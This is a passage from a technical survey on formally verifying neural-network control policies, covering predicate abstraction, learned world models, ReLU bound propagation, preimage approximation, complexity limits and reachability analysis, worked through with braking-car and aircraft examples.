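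Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann automated the choice of predicates in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (2023). Their method starts with no predicates, and whenever it finds a path from a starting group to an unsafe one, it looks for a real run that follows the path. If the run it tries doesn't work, it adds predicates and starts again. This is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a standard technique for checking software, but a neural policy adds a new kind of false alarm.

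The braking car illustrates both kinds. If it starts at suitable values, its distance is always a multiple of 2.5 cm and its speed a multiple of 0.5 m/s, so it has finitely many states. Suppose it uses the 12 m threshold and starts at 10 m/s from at least 12.5 m but less than 13 m. The property to prove is that it is never closer than 11.5 m while moving at 10 m/s. This holds because the car coasts once and then brakes. Only groups at 10 m/s matter, since the car never returns to that speed after it brakes.

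With a single cut at 11.5 m, the solver finds a transition into the unsafe group, because a car at 12.2 m coasts to 11.2 m. But no car from the starting range can get there in one step. This false alarm comes from the car's motion, and the method removes it by adding a cut at 12.5 m, from which a car coasts to 11.5 m.

The next suspicious path coasts twice. A car could follow it from 12.8 m to 11.8 m and then 10.8 m, but the policy brakes at 11.8 m. The solver allowed the second step because the policy coasts in another state of the same group, for example at 12 m, so this false alarm comes from the policy's decisions. The method adds a cut at 12 m to separate the two states, and another at 13 m because coasting from there leads to 12 m. Every start lies between 12.5 and 13 m, and the car coasts from there to between 11.5 and 12 m. The policy brakes throughout that group, which completes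 the proof.

The useful cut was at the decision boundary. If the solver had returned 12.2 m instead of 12 m, the method would have cut at 12.2 m and needed at least one more round. Vinzent and colleagues leave a more exact description of the boundary to future work.

The method is complete because the state space is finite and each round separates at least two states that were grouped together. In the worst case, however, every state ends up in its own group. The table gives running times in seconds for policies that had two hidden layers and ignored move costs. In the blocks tasks, the policy rearranges stacks without putting too many blocks on the table. In the 8-puzzle, it slides tiles while avoiding certain positions.

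| Task | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 8.6, safe | 13.4, safe | 81.9, safe |
| 6 blocks | 255.3, safe | 280.7, safe | 5,934, safe |
| 8 blocks | 29,156, safe | No answer in 12 hours | No answer in 12 hours |
| 8-puzzle | 280.5, unsafe | 39,868, safe | 42,286, safe |

Taking the cost of moves into account raised the time for 4 blocks and 64 neurons per layer from 82 seconds to about seven hours. Across all 27 policies, the method proved 14 safe and 6 unsafe, and could not decide the other 7. A general-purpose model checker, nuXmv, proved none safe, though it was faster on three of the six unsafe ones. Networks with 64 neurons per layer are tiny by current standards, so the method is far too slow for most trained policies.

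Moves in these tasks sometimes fail, and the method treats every possible failure as if it could happen at any time. A policy that reaches an unsafe state once in a million runs therefore counts as unsafe. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to decide whether the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a chosen limit. Running it repeatedly with different limits gives an upper and a lower bound on that probability, so an engineer can tell whether the policy is dangerous or the abstraction is too coarse.

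Another way to avoid the hardest solver queries is to train the policy on groups of states. A network that receives only the group, not the exact state, must act the same way throughout the group, so one query per group is enough. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues) takes a similar approach, combining training with counterexample-guided refinement. The policy can't distinguish between states in the same group, so a misplaced boundary can make it brake too early or too late.

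### Models learned from data

All these methods need equations or rules for the environment. If none are available, an engineer can estimate the transition probabilities from recorded steps and use intervals to allow for sampling error. If 5 per cent of 1,000 independent steps from a state lead to a particular next state, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of 0.7 to 9.3 per cent for the true probability, with 95 per cent confidence. If the engineer wants 95 per cent confidence that 10,000 such intervals are all correct, each has to be nearly twice as wide.

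Intervals of this kind hold for any policy, but computing them requires data on every action in every state. The sepsis model has 717 states and 25 actions, so a thousand steps for each state-action pair would total 17.9 million steps, or more than 1,000 treatment decisions per patient in the records.

A learned world model, often a neural network that predicts what the environment will do next, usually comes with a weaker guarantee based on average error. Suppose such a model predicts the next group of states that the closed loop will enter. Its error in a state is the largest difference between the real and predicted probability of any set of next groups. Let $\bar\varepsilon$ be the average error over the first $k$ steps of real runs. If real and predicted runs start alike and each group is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then

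$$\big|P_{\text{real}}(\text{failure within } k \text{ steps}) - P_{\text{model}}(\text{failure within } k \text{ steps})\big| \leq k\,\bar\varepsilon .$$

This follows from matching a real run with a predicted one step by step. The chance that they separate at a given step is at most the average error at that step, so the chance that they separate at any point is at most the sum of those errors. With an average error of 0.001 and 100 steps, a failure probability of 2 per cent in the model could mean up to 12 per cent in reality. After 1,000 steps, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and is no longer informative.

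The average error is itself estimated from a sample. In a deterministic environment, where each prediction is either right or wrong, estimating the error rate to within 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence can take about 1.5 million independent steps. If no prediction is wrong, 3,000 steps are enough to put the rate below 0.001 with the same confidence. The confidence level describes how reliable the sampling is, not the share of states in which the model is right.

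Ordinary testing is often more efficient for estimating a single failure rate. The same 3,000 correct predictions add 10 percentage points of uncertainty over 100 steps, while 3,000 complete runs with no failures give an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. The model's advantage is that one error estimate covers every property over the same steps, and a model checker can show where the risk arises.

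The average also covers only the policy that produced the data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a rarely used shortcut that the model predicts to be safe, but the data contain no record of the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange describes current estimates of model error as conservative and often static, because they assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored state space. He proposes updating the error estimate as the robot collects data and treating routes with too little data as uncertified. This is a research agenda, and it is still an open problem how to do the difficult part, which is keeping the estimate valid while the policy changes.

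### Simpler copies of a policy

Distillation trains a simpler policy, such as a small decision tree, to imitate a large one. A proof about the copy is informative about the original only if the two rarely disagree. By the same argument, if they disagree on a fraction $\eta$ of the decisions in the original's runs, their failure probabilities over $k$ steps differ by at most $k\eta$.

A copy can agree with the original policy in almost every state and still have a very different crash rate. Suppose the original policy for the car has the faulty 10.5 m threshold and the copy has a threshold of 11 m. At 10 m/s, they disagree only between 10.5 and 11 m, which is 0.5 per cent of the distances up to 100 m, but all of those states are critical. Of the starts beyond 11 m, the original crashes from half and the copy from none. The bound is exact here because half of the original's runs contain one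 decision on which the two disagree.

The safest remedy is to deploy the copy, so that the proof applies to the policy in use. Delgrange's framework similarly avoids the problem by having the agent learn its policy directly on the world model's states.

### When the deployed system differs from the model

The rules of the 8-puzzle are the model, so a proof about the model very likely holds for the game itself. With a physical system, the proof may not hold if the model leaves something out. For example, the bound of zero for the bouncing ball assumes that the policy sees the ball's exact height and speed and that every bounce loses exactly 10 per cent of the energy. Bacci and Parker left out noise in the sensors and in the environment's response to keep the focus on random policies.

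Delay is another common omission. The car with the 12 m threshold, travelling at 10 m/s, is between 11 and 12 m from the obstacle when its controller first commands braking. If the brakes respond 0.1 s late, the car travels 1 m further and still stops in time, but if they respond 0.2 s late, it hits the obstacle in every run.

In *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026) include such delays in the model. They add a switch that hands control to a simpler, more robust controller when an observation takes too long to arrive. They model the switch as a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks, and convert it into an MDP whose actions are the waiting time and the choice of backup controller. A model checker then searches for settings that guarantee the safety requirements and best balance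 goals such as comfort and efficiency. The result still depends on how well the model describes the delays, and the model may omit long delays that never occurred in the measurements.

A monitor can compare the running system with its model, but the warning may come too late. On the wet road, the car's speed after the first braking step is 9.6 m/s instead of the expected 9.5. The difference reveals the mismatch, but with the 12 m threshold the car can no longer stop in time.

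The engineer can also widen the model in advance to include every braking rate from 4 to 5 m/s². The 12 m threshold then fails the check and a 13.5 m threshold passes, but with the longer threshold the car brakes earlier than necessary on a dry road. The wider model would also be wrong on ice, where the car might brake at only 1 m/s² and need 50 m to stop.

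## Finding where the policy network switches action

Several of the methods above depend on what a policy network does throughout a region. A cluster of states can share a single query only if the network provably chooses the same action in all of them, and predicate abstraction uses a solver to check whether the network ever takes a given action in a given group. Each of these checks concerns a single decision, so general tools for verifying neural networks can perform them.

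### Turning the question into constraints

Suppose a small network controls the braking car at different speeds. It has three hidden units, each of which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, a common building block of neural networks:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(d), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(v), \qquad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(5 - v).$$

The score for coasting is $h_1 + 5$ and the score for braking is $1.6h_2 + h_3$. The car coasts if the first score is at least as high as the second. Distance and speed are never negative, so $h_1 = d$ and $h_2 = v$, and the difference between the scores is

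$$g(d,v) = d + 5 - 1.6v - \mathrm{ReLU}(5 - v).$$

An engineer wants to know whether the network ever coasts between 1 and 2 m from the obstacle at speeds of 4 to 6 m/s. A car that coasts there can no longer stop in time, except from exactly 2 m at 4 m/s. The engineer writes the question as a list of constraints: $1 \leq d \leq 2$, $4 \leq v \leq 6$, the network's equations, and $g \geq 0$. If no $d$ and $v$ satisfy them all, the network never coasts in this box.

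Every constraint is linear except the one for $h_3$, which becomes linear once its case is known:

- If $v \leq 5$, then $h_3 = 5 - v$ and $g = d - 0.6v$, which is at most $2 - 2.4 = -0.4$.
- If $v \geq 5$, then $h_3 = 0$ and $g = d + 5 - 1.6v$, which is at most $2 + 5 - 8 = -1$.

Neither case allows $g \geq 0$, so the network always brakes in this box.

Marabou, the solver that Vinzent and colleagues used, also works by splitting ReLU units into cases. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units has $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) combinations of cases, too many to list. The solver can skip most of them because many units cannot change case within a small box, just as $h_1$ and $h_2$ cannot here. It can also drop a branch as soon as its constraints contradict each other. Marabou is sound and complete, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of units it has to split.

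### Bounding the scores by hand

A tool can also compute an enclosure of all the network's possible outputs for the box instead of solving the constraints exactly. The simplest way is to propagate intervals through the network. In the example, the coasting score lies between 6 and 7, and the braking score between $1.6 \times 4 + 0 = 6.4$ and $1.6 \times 6 + 1 = 10.6$. These ranges overlap, so they don't rule out coasting. But the braking score never falls to 6.4, because that would require a speed of 4 m/s in one term and at least 5 m/s in the other.

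Linear bounds avoid this problem by keeping track of how each term depends on the inputs. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading tool of this kind works. If the input $z$ of a ReLU unit lies between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$, two straight lines enclose its output:

$$\alpha z \;\leq\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\leq\; \frac{u}{u - \ell}(z - \ell), \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1.$$

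The tool starts at the output and works backward, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines. In the example, $5 - v$ lies between −1 and 1. An upper bound on $g$ needs the lower line for $h_3$, because $h_3$ has a minus sign in $g$:

$$g \leq d + 5 - 1.6v - \alpha(5 - v).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the right-hand side is $d - 0.6v$, which is at most −0.4. This single calculation proves that the network always brakes in the box. With $\alpha = 0$, the bound is 0.6, no better than the interval bound. The $\alpha$ in the tool's name refers to these slopes, which the tool adjusts by gradient descent to tighten the bounds.

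If the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the box and bounds each part separately, which is called branch and bound. To choose which input to split, it can multiply the width of each input's range by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound and pick the input with the largest product. With $\alpha = 0$, the products are 1 for distance and $1.6 \times 2 = 3.2$ for speed, so the tool cuts the speed range in half at 5 m/s. The ReLU is now linear in each half, and the bounds are −0.4 and −1, the same as in the two cases above.

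The tool can also split on ReLU units, and the $\beta$ in its name refers to multipliers that carry the effect of such a split through the rest of the network. A network has finitely many ReLU cases, so splitting on all of them always ends with an answer, whereas repeatedly halving the input region may never end if the score difference only just touches zero.

One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once. In the survey comparison by Marzari and colleagues, many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu. On policies trained by reinforcement learning, however, bound propagation was faster than the exact solvers as the number of checks grew.

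### Safe, violated or undecided

Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the enclosure of the network's outputs for a box, and $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of unsafe outputs. Bounds can lead to three verdicts:

- **Safe:** $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{Y}$ do not overlap, so no state in the box produces an unsafe output.
- **Violated:** $\mathcal{R}$ lies wholly inside $\mathcal{Y}$, so every state in the box produces one.
- **Undecided:** $\mathcal{R}$ lies partly inside $\mathcal{Y}$.

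The table shows these verdicts for three boxes at speeds of 4 to 6 m/s. For illustration, coasting is treated as the unsafe output in each. The lower bounds come from the upper line for $h_3$, which gives $g \geq d - 1.1v + 2$.

| Distance | Bounds on $g$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 m | −3.6 to −0.4 | Safe |
| 3 to 4 m | −1.6 to 1.6 | Undecided |
| 5 to 6 m | 0.4 to 3.6 | Violated |

A box can be undecided because the bounds are loose or because the network switches action inside it. Running the network once may show which. At 4 m and 4 m/s, $g$ is 1.6, so the network coasts, and the claim that it never coasts between 3 and 4 m is false. alpha-beta-CROWN therefore searches for a counterexample before it computes bounds, and again in the smaller boxes as it splits. If it runs out of time, it returns "unknown".

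The survey's definition of reachability-based verification includes only the middle condition. Under this definition, a property is violated if and only if $\mathcal{R}$ lies inside $\mathcal{Y}$, so the box from 3 to 4 m would pass despite the counterexample. The survey's example also defines $\mathcal{Y}$ incorrectly. A robot facing an obstacle must not drive forward, so $\mathcal{Y}$ should contain the outputs in which "forward" has the highest score. Instead, it contains the outputs in which turning left or right scores higher than driving forward, which is the safe condition. Under a literal reading, a robot that always turns away would then violate the property.

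### Mapping the whole region

A verdict on a box does not give the extent of the region in which the network takes an unsafe action. Preimage methods compute that region. For the example network, the preimage of coasting consists of two pieces, one for each case of the ReLU:

$$\{v \leq 5,\ d \geq 0.6v\} \quad \text{and} \quad \{v \geq 5,\ d \geq 1.6v - 5\}.$$

The sloping edges of these pieces are the decision boundary. Computing every piece exactly is possible for small networks, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units.

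*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) approximates the preimage with linear bounds. Wherever a lower bound on $g$ is at least zero, $g$ is too, so in the undecided box the network is certain to coast wherever $d - 1.1v + 2 \geq 0$. This region lies inside the preimage and covers 76 per cent of the part within the box. Splitting the box at 5 m/s makes the bounds exact and raises the coverage to 100 per cent.

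In a larger network, PREMAP keeps a queue of boxes and repeatedly splits the box where it estimates the most volume is missing. It tries a cut along each input and keeps the most promising cut. It can stop at any time with a valid result, because the random samples affect only where it cuts. For one small region of CartPole, splitting on inputs gave three pieces, while splitting on ReLU units gave 106. ReLU splitting is more useful for images, which have too many inputs to try one by one.

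The same method can use upper bounds to enclose the preimage from outside. An inner approximation of an unsafe region leaves out some unsafe states, so avoiding all of them requires an outer approximation. The decision boundary lies between the inner and outer approximations. For CartPole, Zhang and colleagues computed an outer approximation with 1.25 times the true volume in 11 seconds, using 22 pieces.

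A preimage can also provide a guarantee for a policy that fails an all-or-nothing check. One test used a set of states in which a moon lander is descending fast and should fire its main engine. PREMAP took 429 seconds to show that the trained network does so in at least 90 per cent of these states by volume. The network may make mistakes in the other 10 per cent, or the approximation may just not have covered them yet.

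### Exact, sound and sampled preimages compared

The survey also compares preimage methods, with results from Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*. That paper introduces RF-ProVe, which gives up the sound guarantee in return for fewer pieces. It works as follows:

1. Sample 20,000 states and record whether the network takes the chosen action in each.
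2. Train many small decision trees on these samples. Each tree cuts the state space into boxes.
3. Keep the boxes in which every sample has the chosen action.
4. Draw new samples from any box that contains too few, and discard the box if any of them has a different action.

The rule for passed tests also gives the number of samples required per box, $n = \ln\delta / \ln R$, where $R$ is the smallest acceptable share of correct states and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of error. For $R = 0.995$ and $\delta = 0.001$, each box requires 1,379 samples.

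An older method, ε-ProVe, also uses sampling but builds a single tree, which tends to produce many more boxes. The table compares both methods with PREMAP and with the exact method of Matoba and Fleuret. Coverage is the share of the preimage that a method finds, and error is the share of its answer that lies outside the preimage. The figures for VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, are averages over a set of networks.

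| Task | Method | Coverage | Error | Pieces | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 100% | 0% | 131 | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 90.8% | 0% | 15 | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.02% | 122 | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.06% | 15 | 0.3 |
| CartPole | PREMAP | 75.5% | 0% | 66 | 32.4 |
| CartPole | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.27% | 72 | 2 |
| CartPole | RF-ProVe | 76.8% | 0.3% | 22 | 4.5 |
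| LunarLander | PREMAP | 75.1% | 0% | 97 | 85.4 |
| LunarLander | ε-ProVe | 76.5% | 0.5% | 440 | 12.2 |
| LunarLander | RF-ProVe | 75.6% | 0.3% | 42 | 59 |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 78.7% | 0% | 1,002 | 656 |
| Dubin's rejoin | ε-ProVe | 85.0% | 0.3% | 4,929 | 260 |
| Dubin's rejoin | RF-ProVe | 90.1% | 0.3% | 136 | 66 |

The exact method took an hour and three quarters on the VCAS networks, which have one hidden layer of 21 units. It could not handle the larger networks for CartPole and LunarLander, which have two layers of 64 units, or the one for Dubin's rejoin, which has two layers of 256. In Dubin's rejoin, an aircraft has to take up a position near a leader.

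The methods aimed for 90 per cent coverage on VCAS and Dubin's rejoin and 75 per cent on CartPole and LunarLander, so the coverage figures mostly reflect these stopping targets. Dubin's rejoin was the only task on which any method missed its target. ε-ProVe ran into memory problems there, and PREMAP's 1,002 pieces suggest that it reached the limit of 1,000 splits that Zhang and colleagues set in their own experiments. RF-ProVe needed the fewest pieces, or tied for the fewest, on every task, but ε-ProVe was faster on CartPole and LunarLander.

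The chosen actions were ordinary ones, such as pushing the cart left or reporting that no other aircraft is in conflict, although the survey's caption describes the regions as unsafe preimages. The table therefore compares how well the methods map the inputs that lead a network to choose a given action. It doesn't measure how often these networks are unsafe.

RF-ProVe's guarantees are also weaker than they appear. The 0.1 per cent risk applies to each box separately, so if the method tests 1,000 bad boxes, about one may pass. The method draws no new samples for a box that already holds 1,379 training samples, even though it picked that box because those samples all agreed. The paper's theorem on coverage requires far more samples than the experiments used. For CartPole, with four inputs and trees of depth five, it requires more than a billion, compared with the 20,000 used. The paper instead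 estimates coverage from 10,000 test samples.

An error of 0.3 per cent may still be too high for a safety argument. The wrong states probably lie along the decision boundary, where the sampled boxes extend past it. The car's faulty 10.5 m threshold showed how much damage a narrow band of wrong decisions can do. Sampled preimages are better suited to finding regions for further training or testing than to proving that a region is safe.

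### What the hardness results imply

*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies two results from complexity theory to policy networks: deciding whether any input in a region violates a property is NP-complete, and counting the inputs that do is #P-complete.

NP-completeness means that a violation is easy to check by running the network on the input that causes it, but finding one can be as hard as any problem whose answers are easy to check. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can decide every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. A proof of safety generally has no equally short check, because it has to account for every possible input.

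This applies to the worst case, so particular networks may still get fast answers. Even for one network, the difficulty can change abruptly with the size of the input change allowed. When Zhang and colleagues ran alpha-beta-CROWN on an image classifier, it took 3.4 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.026 in each pixel's brightness would alter the classification. For changes of up to 0.04, it stopped after 267 seconds without an answer.

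Counting the inputs that violate a property is at least as hard as deciding whether the property holds, because it holds exactly when the count is zero. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this counting problem for neural networks and gave an exact method and a faster randomised one with a probabilistic bound. Its hardness result implies that exact counting would probably remain impractical for large networks even with a perfect tool for yes-or-no questions. Computing an exact map is at least as hard as counting, and the map may have too many pieces to write down.

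Random sampling can estimate the unsafe share of a region to within one percentage point in about 10,000 runs of the network, however large the network is. But an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two of the true number of unsafe states would reveal whether that number is zero, so producing one is as hard as deciding whether any unsafe state exists. Sampling therefore measures large unsafe regions well but cannot reliably rule out small ones.

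### Passing every check and still crashing

Checking every state still verifies only one decision at a time. An obvious requirement for the car is that the network never coasts into the obstacle at the next step, so it must not coast when $d < 0.1v$. The bound $g \leq d - 0.6v$ holds at every speed and is negative whenever $d < 0.1v$, so the example network meets this requirement at all distances and speeds.

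Suppose the car starts 20 m from the obstacle at 12 m/s. At that speed the network coasts whenever the distance is at least $1.6 \times 12 - 5 = 14.2$ m. The car moves to 18.8, 17.6, 16.4, 15.2 and then 14 m, where the network begins to brake. Stopping from 12 m/s takes 14.4 m, so the car hits the obstacle at 2 m/s after braking all the way. The mistake was coasting at 15.2 m, even though the next step was still safe.

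A stricter requirement, that the network coast only if braking can still stop the car in time afterwards, would have exposed that mistake. The network meets this requirement at speeds up to 10 m/s. If the car can stop in time at the start, it can therefore still do so after every decision, so here the one-step checks prove that it can stop in time throughout the run. But the requirement depends on the braking distance, which is determined by the car's motion, not the network. More complicated systems rarely have a simple formula for the states from which recovery is still possible.

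Checks for robustness to sensor noise have a similar gap. If the policy has only a few discrete actions, such a check can show that noise never changes the chosen action, but that action may already be wrong. If the action is continuous, such as a steering angle, the check usually allows it to vary a little. The survey mentions that errors can build up over a run even when the policy is robust at every step. For example, an error that shifts a car sideways by at most 1 cm per step could move it a metre in 100 steps if later steering does not correct it. Whether the steering corrects the error or makes it worse depends on the closed loop, so the check has to propagate bounds through the car's motion as well as the network.

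## Computing forward the states a controlled system can enter

Forward reachability analysis computes sets that contain every state the controlled system can enter from a given set of initial states. At each step, it bounds the actions the policy can choose, then bounds the states those actions can lead to. Most of the difficulty is in keeping these over-approximations from growing.

### One cycle of the computation

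Let $\overline{X}_t$ be a set that contains every state the system can be in at step $t$. At the start, it encloses the initial states. Each cycle then has four steps:

1. Bound the policy's output over $\overline{X}_t$.
2. Apply the equations of motion to the states in $\overline{X}_t$ and the actions within those bounds.
3. Enclose the result in a new set, $\overline{X}_{t+1}$.
4. Check whether $\overline{X}_{t+1}$ overlaps the unsafe states. If not, begin the next cycle.

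*ReachLipBnB* (2022) gives the conditions to check over $T$ steps. If $\mathcal{A}_t$ is the set of states to avoid at step $t$ and $\mathcal{G}$ is the goal, they are

$$\overline{X}_t \cap \mathcal{A}_t = \varnothing \ \text{ for } t = 0, \dots, T \qquad \text{and} \qquad \overline{X}_T \subseteq \mathcal{G}.$$

Each enclosure contains all the states that the previous one can lead to, so if the enclosures meet both conditions, every real run does too. An overlap with the unsafe states may be a real danger or a false alarm.

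Real systems also move between decisions. A robot could pass through a thin wall in the 0.1 s between two checks, so tools for continuous motion compute a flowpipe, a set that encloses every state the system passes through while the policy holds its action constant.

A proof for $T$ steps does not cover step $T+1$. It extends to all later steps if some $\overline{X}_t$ lies inside an earlier enclosure, because the system then stays within the sets already checked, but this may never happen. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that reachability over unlimited time is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every such question, even when the physical system is trivial and the network has a fixed depth and only three inputs and outputs. When applied repeatedly to its own output, such a network can simulate a simple computer with two counters,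 so predicting which states it reaches is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will halt.

### How over-approximation accumulates

Suppose a system moves according to $x' = x + u$, and the policy chooses $u = -0.5x$. Each step halves the distance from zero, so states in $[-1, 1]$ move to $[-0.5, 0.5]$.

A tool that keeps only ranges finds that $u$ lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. If it then combines every state with every action, it includes $x = 1$ with $u = 0.5$, although the policy chooses $u = -0.5$ there. The enclosure becomes $[-1.5, 1.5]$, three times as wide as the true set. Repeating the calculation from this larger set extends the enclosure to 2.25 after the second step, so the tool raises a false alarm if the system must stay between −2 and 2.

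Dividing the initial interval into smaller ones delays the growth. The table gives the largest distance from zero that each calculation allows.

| Steps | True set | One interval | 100 intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 0.58 |

The 100 intervals start out narrow, but each grows by half at every step. With more state variables, the number of boxes soon becomes as unmanageable as it does for a grid. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) limits the computation by dividing the states coarsely to bound the network and more finely to follow the system's motion.

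A better remedy is to record how the action depends on the state, so that the policy's corrections shrink the enclosure as well as the true set. Suppose the linear bounds used to verify a network in isolation show that $u$ is always within 0.01 of $-0.5x$. Then $x'$ is within 0.01 of $0.5x$, and the half-width $w$ of the enclosure becomes $0.5w + 0.01$ at each step. It is 0.05 after five steps and eventually settles at 0.02.

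Bounding the policy and the motion as one function has the same effect. Li and colleagues describe how to give alpha-beta-CROWN the whole one-step map, here $x + \pi(x)$, and apply the bounds repeatedly to follow the system over successive steps.

### Intervals, zonotopes and Taylor models

The way a tool represents sets determines how much of this dependence it can keep. The simplest representation is a box, which stores one interval per variable. A box takes little computation but cannot record that two variables change together. It can also grow when the set only rotates. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is about 1.4 times as wide. After eight such turns the square is back where it started, but a tool that replaces the set with a new box after each turn ends up with one 16 times as wide.

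A zonotope stores a centre $c$ and a list of directions $g_i$:

$$\{\, c + \varepsilon_1 g_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_m g_m \;:\; -1 \leq \varepsilon_i \leq 1 \,\}.$$

Variables that share an $\varepsilon_i$ change together. In the example above, the state is $\varepsilon$, the action is $-0.5\varepsilon$, and their sum is exactly $0.5\varepsilon$. Zonotopes represent linear motion, including rotation, without error. However, each ReLU unit that might be on or off adds another $\varepsilon_i$ to cover the uncertainty, so a tool must eventually merge some directions and accept a larger set.

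Zonotopes have flat sides and no hollows, so they fit curved sets poorly. The points $(x, x^2)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1 form a thin curve, but any zonotope around it also contains the region inside the bend. A Taylor model can represent this curve exactly. It consists of a polynomial $p$ and an interval $I$ that covers the remaining error:

$$f(x) \in p(x) + I \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the domain.}$$

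Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, add and multiply two Taylor models as an example, for $x$ between −1 and 1. One is $1 - 0.5x^2$ with an error of up to 0.1 either way, and the other is $x + 0.1x^4$ with an error of up to 0.2. Their sum is $1 + x - 0.5x^2 + 0.1x^4$, with an error of up to 0.3. Their product, without terms above the fourth power, is $x - 0.5x^3 + 0.1x^4$, with an error of up to 0.38, which covers the omitted term $-0.05x^6$ as well as the original errors. The paper prints the product as $x - x^3 + x^4$, which has the wrong coefficients.

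The extra precision takes more memory and time. A fourth-order polynomial in 12 variables can have 1,820 terms, compared with 13 for a linear one. ReLU has a corner that no polynomial matches exactly, so the tool approximates it with a polynomial and adds the difference to $I$.

### When the policy switches action

All three representations have trouble with a policy that chooses between separate actions. Suppose $x$ is an aircraft's altitude relative to another aircraft, and the two will pass each other after one step. The policy climbs by 1 if $x \geq 0$ and descends by 1 otherwise. From starting altitudes between −0.1 and 0.1, the aircraft ends up 1 to 1.1 above the other or 1 to 1.1 below it. A single interval around both outcomes runs from −1.1 to 1.1. It contains 0, where the aircraft would collide, so the tool raises a false alarm.

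Splitting the starting set at 0, the decision boundary, removes the false alarm because the policy takes the same action throughout each half. Splitting it at 0.05 would not, because the policy still takes different actions in different parts of the piece from −0.1 to 0.05.

A tool can also avoid this false alarm without locating the decision boundary, by applying each possible action to the whole starting set and keeping the two results separate. This gives altitudes from 0.9 to 1.1 and from −1.1 to −0.9, and neither range includes 0. But the calculation includes climbs from −0.1, where the policy would descend. If the property required the aircraft to be at least 0.95 apart, the tool would raise another false alarm, while splitting the starting set at the decision boundary would prove the property.

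A search for switching states helps reachability analysis by showing where to cut a set of states. The resulting pieces may be awkward to represent, however. The decision boundary of the three-unit braking network runs diagonally across the distance-speed plane, so cutting a box along it leaves pieces that aren't boxes. The tool must then use more general shapes or cover the pieces with many small boxes.

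*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) avoids the search by training the network on groups of states, as Trainify does. When an enclosure overlaps several groups, the method splits it along the group boundaries.

Splitting can also create too many sets to follow. With $k$ actions and $T$ steps, there are up to $k^T$ action sequences, or about 3.5 billion for nine actions and ten steps. The actual number is much smaller if few sets cross a decision boundary. A car with the 12 m threshold never coasts again after it starts braking, so over 20 steps it has at most 21 possible action sequences, not $2^{20}$. A tool can merge branches that are close together, but the merged set may include states that neither branch contained.

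### Following every possible action on a grid

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, divide the state space into cells and use a network verifier to find every action the policy might take in each cell. From each cell the system can reach, they apply each of those actions separately and mark as reachable every cell that the resulting states overlap.

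They tested this on the Mountain Car task. The network had five hidden layers of 30 units and imitated a table of action values computed from a model. The main difficulty was cells that seemed to lead back to themselves, as in the coarse grid where a coasting car never got closer to the obstacle. They split these cells until the problem disappeared. Most of the splits were at low speeds, at the bottom of the valley and on a slope the car can barely climb.

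The final grid had 341,523 cells. The verifier ReluVal found 344,127 combinations of cell and action in 73 seconds, so fewer than 1 per cent of the cells contained a switch between actions. A second verifier, Reluplex, needed 16 hours. Testing 100 random states in each cell took longer than ReluVal and missed one action, which could invalidate a proof.

Once the actions were known, following the cells took only a few seconds. The calculation proved that the car reaches the goal from every starting position and speed. The proof still held with disturbances of up to a quarter of the car's full control input. In simulations with the worst disturbance at every step, the car succeeded whenever the disturbance was limited to less than half of the full control input. Part of the gap between the proven and simulated limits may come from over-approximation.

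The second test was VerticalCAS, a simplified aircraft system that advises a pilot to climb, descend or do neither. It has nine advisories and nine networks, one for each previous advisory. The grid had 3.65 million cells, and finding which advisories the networks could give in each cell took 175 processor-hours. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that no near mid-air collision could occur in encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft meet, provided that the other aircraft flies level and the pilot's acceleration stays within set limits.

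The proof failed when the pilot could respond up to three seconds late. An aircraft told to descend might keep climbing until it was above the other one. The system would then tell it to climb, but the pilot might be acting on the old advice to descend, and the cycle could repeat until the aircraft met. Preventing the system from reversing its advice more than once restored the proof.

### What current tools can prove

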